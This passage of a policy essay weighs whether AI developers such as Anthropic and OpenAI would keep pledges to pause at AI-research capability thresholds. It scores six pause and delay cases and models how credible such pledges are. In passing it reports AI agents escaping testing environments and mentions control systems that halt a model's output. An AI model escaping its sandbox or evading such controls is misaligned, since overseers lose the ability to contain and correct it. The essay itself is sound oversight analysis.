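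Anthropic had already paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, and some launches had been delayed. The Straits Times reported that it had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model. Dozens of technical staff had moved from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards. Constantin reported that more than 100 others were now following, including several of the most senior people in capabilities research. Anthropic had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

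Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a complete six-week stop would use up half its lead even if its rivals moved at their ordinary pace. But researchers could still develop new methods and improve existing models during those weeks, and they may recover some of the lost time if the preparation makes the run go better. The real loss is probably well below six weeks, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

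The timing also lowered Anthropic's financial risk in announcing the delay. It had sold its shares earlier that month, so the news could no longer reduce the amount it raised, though it could still hurt existing shareholders, including employees.

Even so, this is the strongest of the six cases. Anthropic had no escape or failed test to explain when it acted, and its competitors were moving ahead. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had attributed a leap in Gemini's performance to self-improvement. Anthropic was also at its AI research threshold or close to it. Constantin reported that the company had said weeks before that it met the threshold, though its share filing was less definite. Anthropic's policy does not require a pause at that threshold, so the delay went beyond what it had promised.

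Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The delay is better evidence for this than most companies have for similar claims. But he also presented it as a demonstration of support for laws he wanted Congress to pass, which would slow his competitors too. A company that cared mainly about winning could have made the same sacrifice to get those laws passed.

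### Fourteen days before reuse

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before letting a model that advances the frontier help build its successors. He recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times interpreted the gap as a sign of pressure from rivals and investors.

Amodei replied that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting immediately on the next generation. He called the wait an experiment and said Anthropic may lengthen it. He has a point, because a fixed wait matters more as the generations get shorter. If training took no time and each model could begin work on its successor only when its wait ended, a 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. A 14-day wait would therefore prevent the most extreme kind of runaway, in which a new generation appears every few days,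 but would still allow progress far faster than anyone could follow.

Anthropic gives up little for now by keeping this promise. At the research speeds used earlier for the 60-day wait, going 14 days without the new model loses less than three days of ordinary progress if the model would raise the speed from 2 to 2.2 times the ordinary pace. The same 14 days lose 70 days of ordinary progress if the model would raise the speed from 5 to 10 times. The promise will therefore become much harder to keep as it becomes most useful.

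Anthropic would have to decide separately to keep a worrying model out of its research for longer, and it has not said what results would lead it to do so.

### How the six cases score

The table applies the five marks of informative conduct to each case. "Threshold" here means the developer's own threshold for AI research.

| Case | Cost | Nearness to the threshold | Rivals' advance meanwhile | Outside checking | Difficulty of reversal |
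|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training, longer for the largest run; total unknown | Unknown; near the cybersecurity threshold | Partial, since Anthropic paused some training too | Of the attack, but apparently not of the pause | Low |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Several weeks of the riskier training; some product work | Close | Partial, since OpenAI paused some training too | METR agreed to review the incidents | Low; most training had resumed by September |
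| OpenAI's September halt | Up to 11 days of work on its top models, and one abandoned run; total unknown | Unknown | Probably; no rival announced a similar halt | None known | Low, except for the abandoned run |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | One launch; lost revenue unknown | Unknown | Yes | None known | Low |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks for one run; total unknown | At it or very close | Yes | Evaluators work inside the company; whether they checked the delay is unknown | Low |
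| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Under three days of progress for a small improvement | At it or very close | Yes | Unknown | Low |

OpenAI's position is hard to judge because it did not publish how close its models were during the summer to the Critical level for AI research. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, one level below Critical.

Both companies are weakest in the last column. Each could have resumed at any time without breaking a contract or asking anyone's permission. Anthropic's staff transfers make its delay slightly harder to reverse, since moving more than 100 people back overnight would cause some disruption. Amodei hopes to formalise the voluntary steps over time but has not yet done so.

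### Could a breaker have done the same?

The cases do show that a leading developer can stop valuable work despite competition and without a government order, contrary to one pessimistic view. Both companies did so, and OpenAI halted nearly all work on its most capable models without waiting for its rivals. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted in August that the company's safeguards would hold under commercial pressure. They held well enough for OpenAI to stop again six weeks later, more completely than before. The halts also gave OpenAI practice, so it now knows which jobs to stop, and it says its control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

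A company's behavior after an embarrassing escape is weaker evidence of what it would do at the threshold. An incident raises K, the penalty for continuing, because staff, customers and officials are watching. If OpenAI had refused to stop training for two weeks in August and its agents had broken out again as a result, it would have been blamed for refusing. It also faced legal risk, and in November California sued it over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments. Even a developer that intended to break its pledge at the threshold would have had good reasons to halt in August and September.

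A company that crosses a research threshold gradually may have no such incident to respond to, and none of OpenAI's decisions came from crossing one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, welcomed the summer's pauses but wanted "predictable" and "verifiable" pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. OpenAI's August slowdown partly followed a rule it had written in advance, but the September halt and the cancelled release were largely judgements made at the time.

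All the halts were also short compared with the years-long stop that Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old security standard might require, so they are not evidence of whether a developer would accept a long pause.

Anthropic's delay deserves more weight than the others, but probably not much more. Suppose 80% of developers that would keep their pledges would have delayed as Anthropic did, and 50% of those that would break them. Someone who was 50% confident beforehand that Anthropic would keep a pledge at the threshold would then be 62% confident, compared with 56% after a pause that sacrificed little. That is far below the 94% that a rival would need in the assurance game, and the 81% it would need if it could put its computers to good use. The percentages are guesses. Anyone arguing for a much higher figure would have to explain why a company that planned to break its word would not have accepted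 a six-week delay in return for the trust it might gain.

### What would be more telling

The first good test of Anthropic's pledge comes in January. The company has promised to delay again if it is not satisfied with its safeguards. A second delay would be harder than the first because it would use up more of any lead and earn less praise. If Anthropic's internal evaluators reported that important safeguards were unfinished, and the company postponed the run again while OpenAI or Google DeepMind released something better, few people could dismiss the delay as publicity. If it went ahead despite such a report, confidence in the pledge should fall sharply.

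If training simply begins in January, outsiders will learn much less, because they won't be able to tell whether the safeguards were ready or Anthropic settled for what it had. Anthropic could make the date more informative by publishing its conditions now and letting the evaluators say whether it has met them.

The 14-day wait will become a better test when Anthropic trains a model that greatly speeds up its research. It would be a good sign if the company lengthened the wait towards 60 days before any law required it, or kept such a model out of its research past day 14 because of a bad test result. It would be a bad sign if the company quietly decided that the model does not "advance the frontier", so that no wait applies.

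OpenAI is still rewriting the framework that contains its promise to halt, and the new version may be the most important evidence about the company, available before any halt occurs. If the new version keeps the promise and lets an outside body decide when it applies, OpenAI will have made the promise harder to escape while it still can. If the new version removes the halt or makes it optional, OpenAI may never visibly break its pledge.
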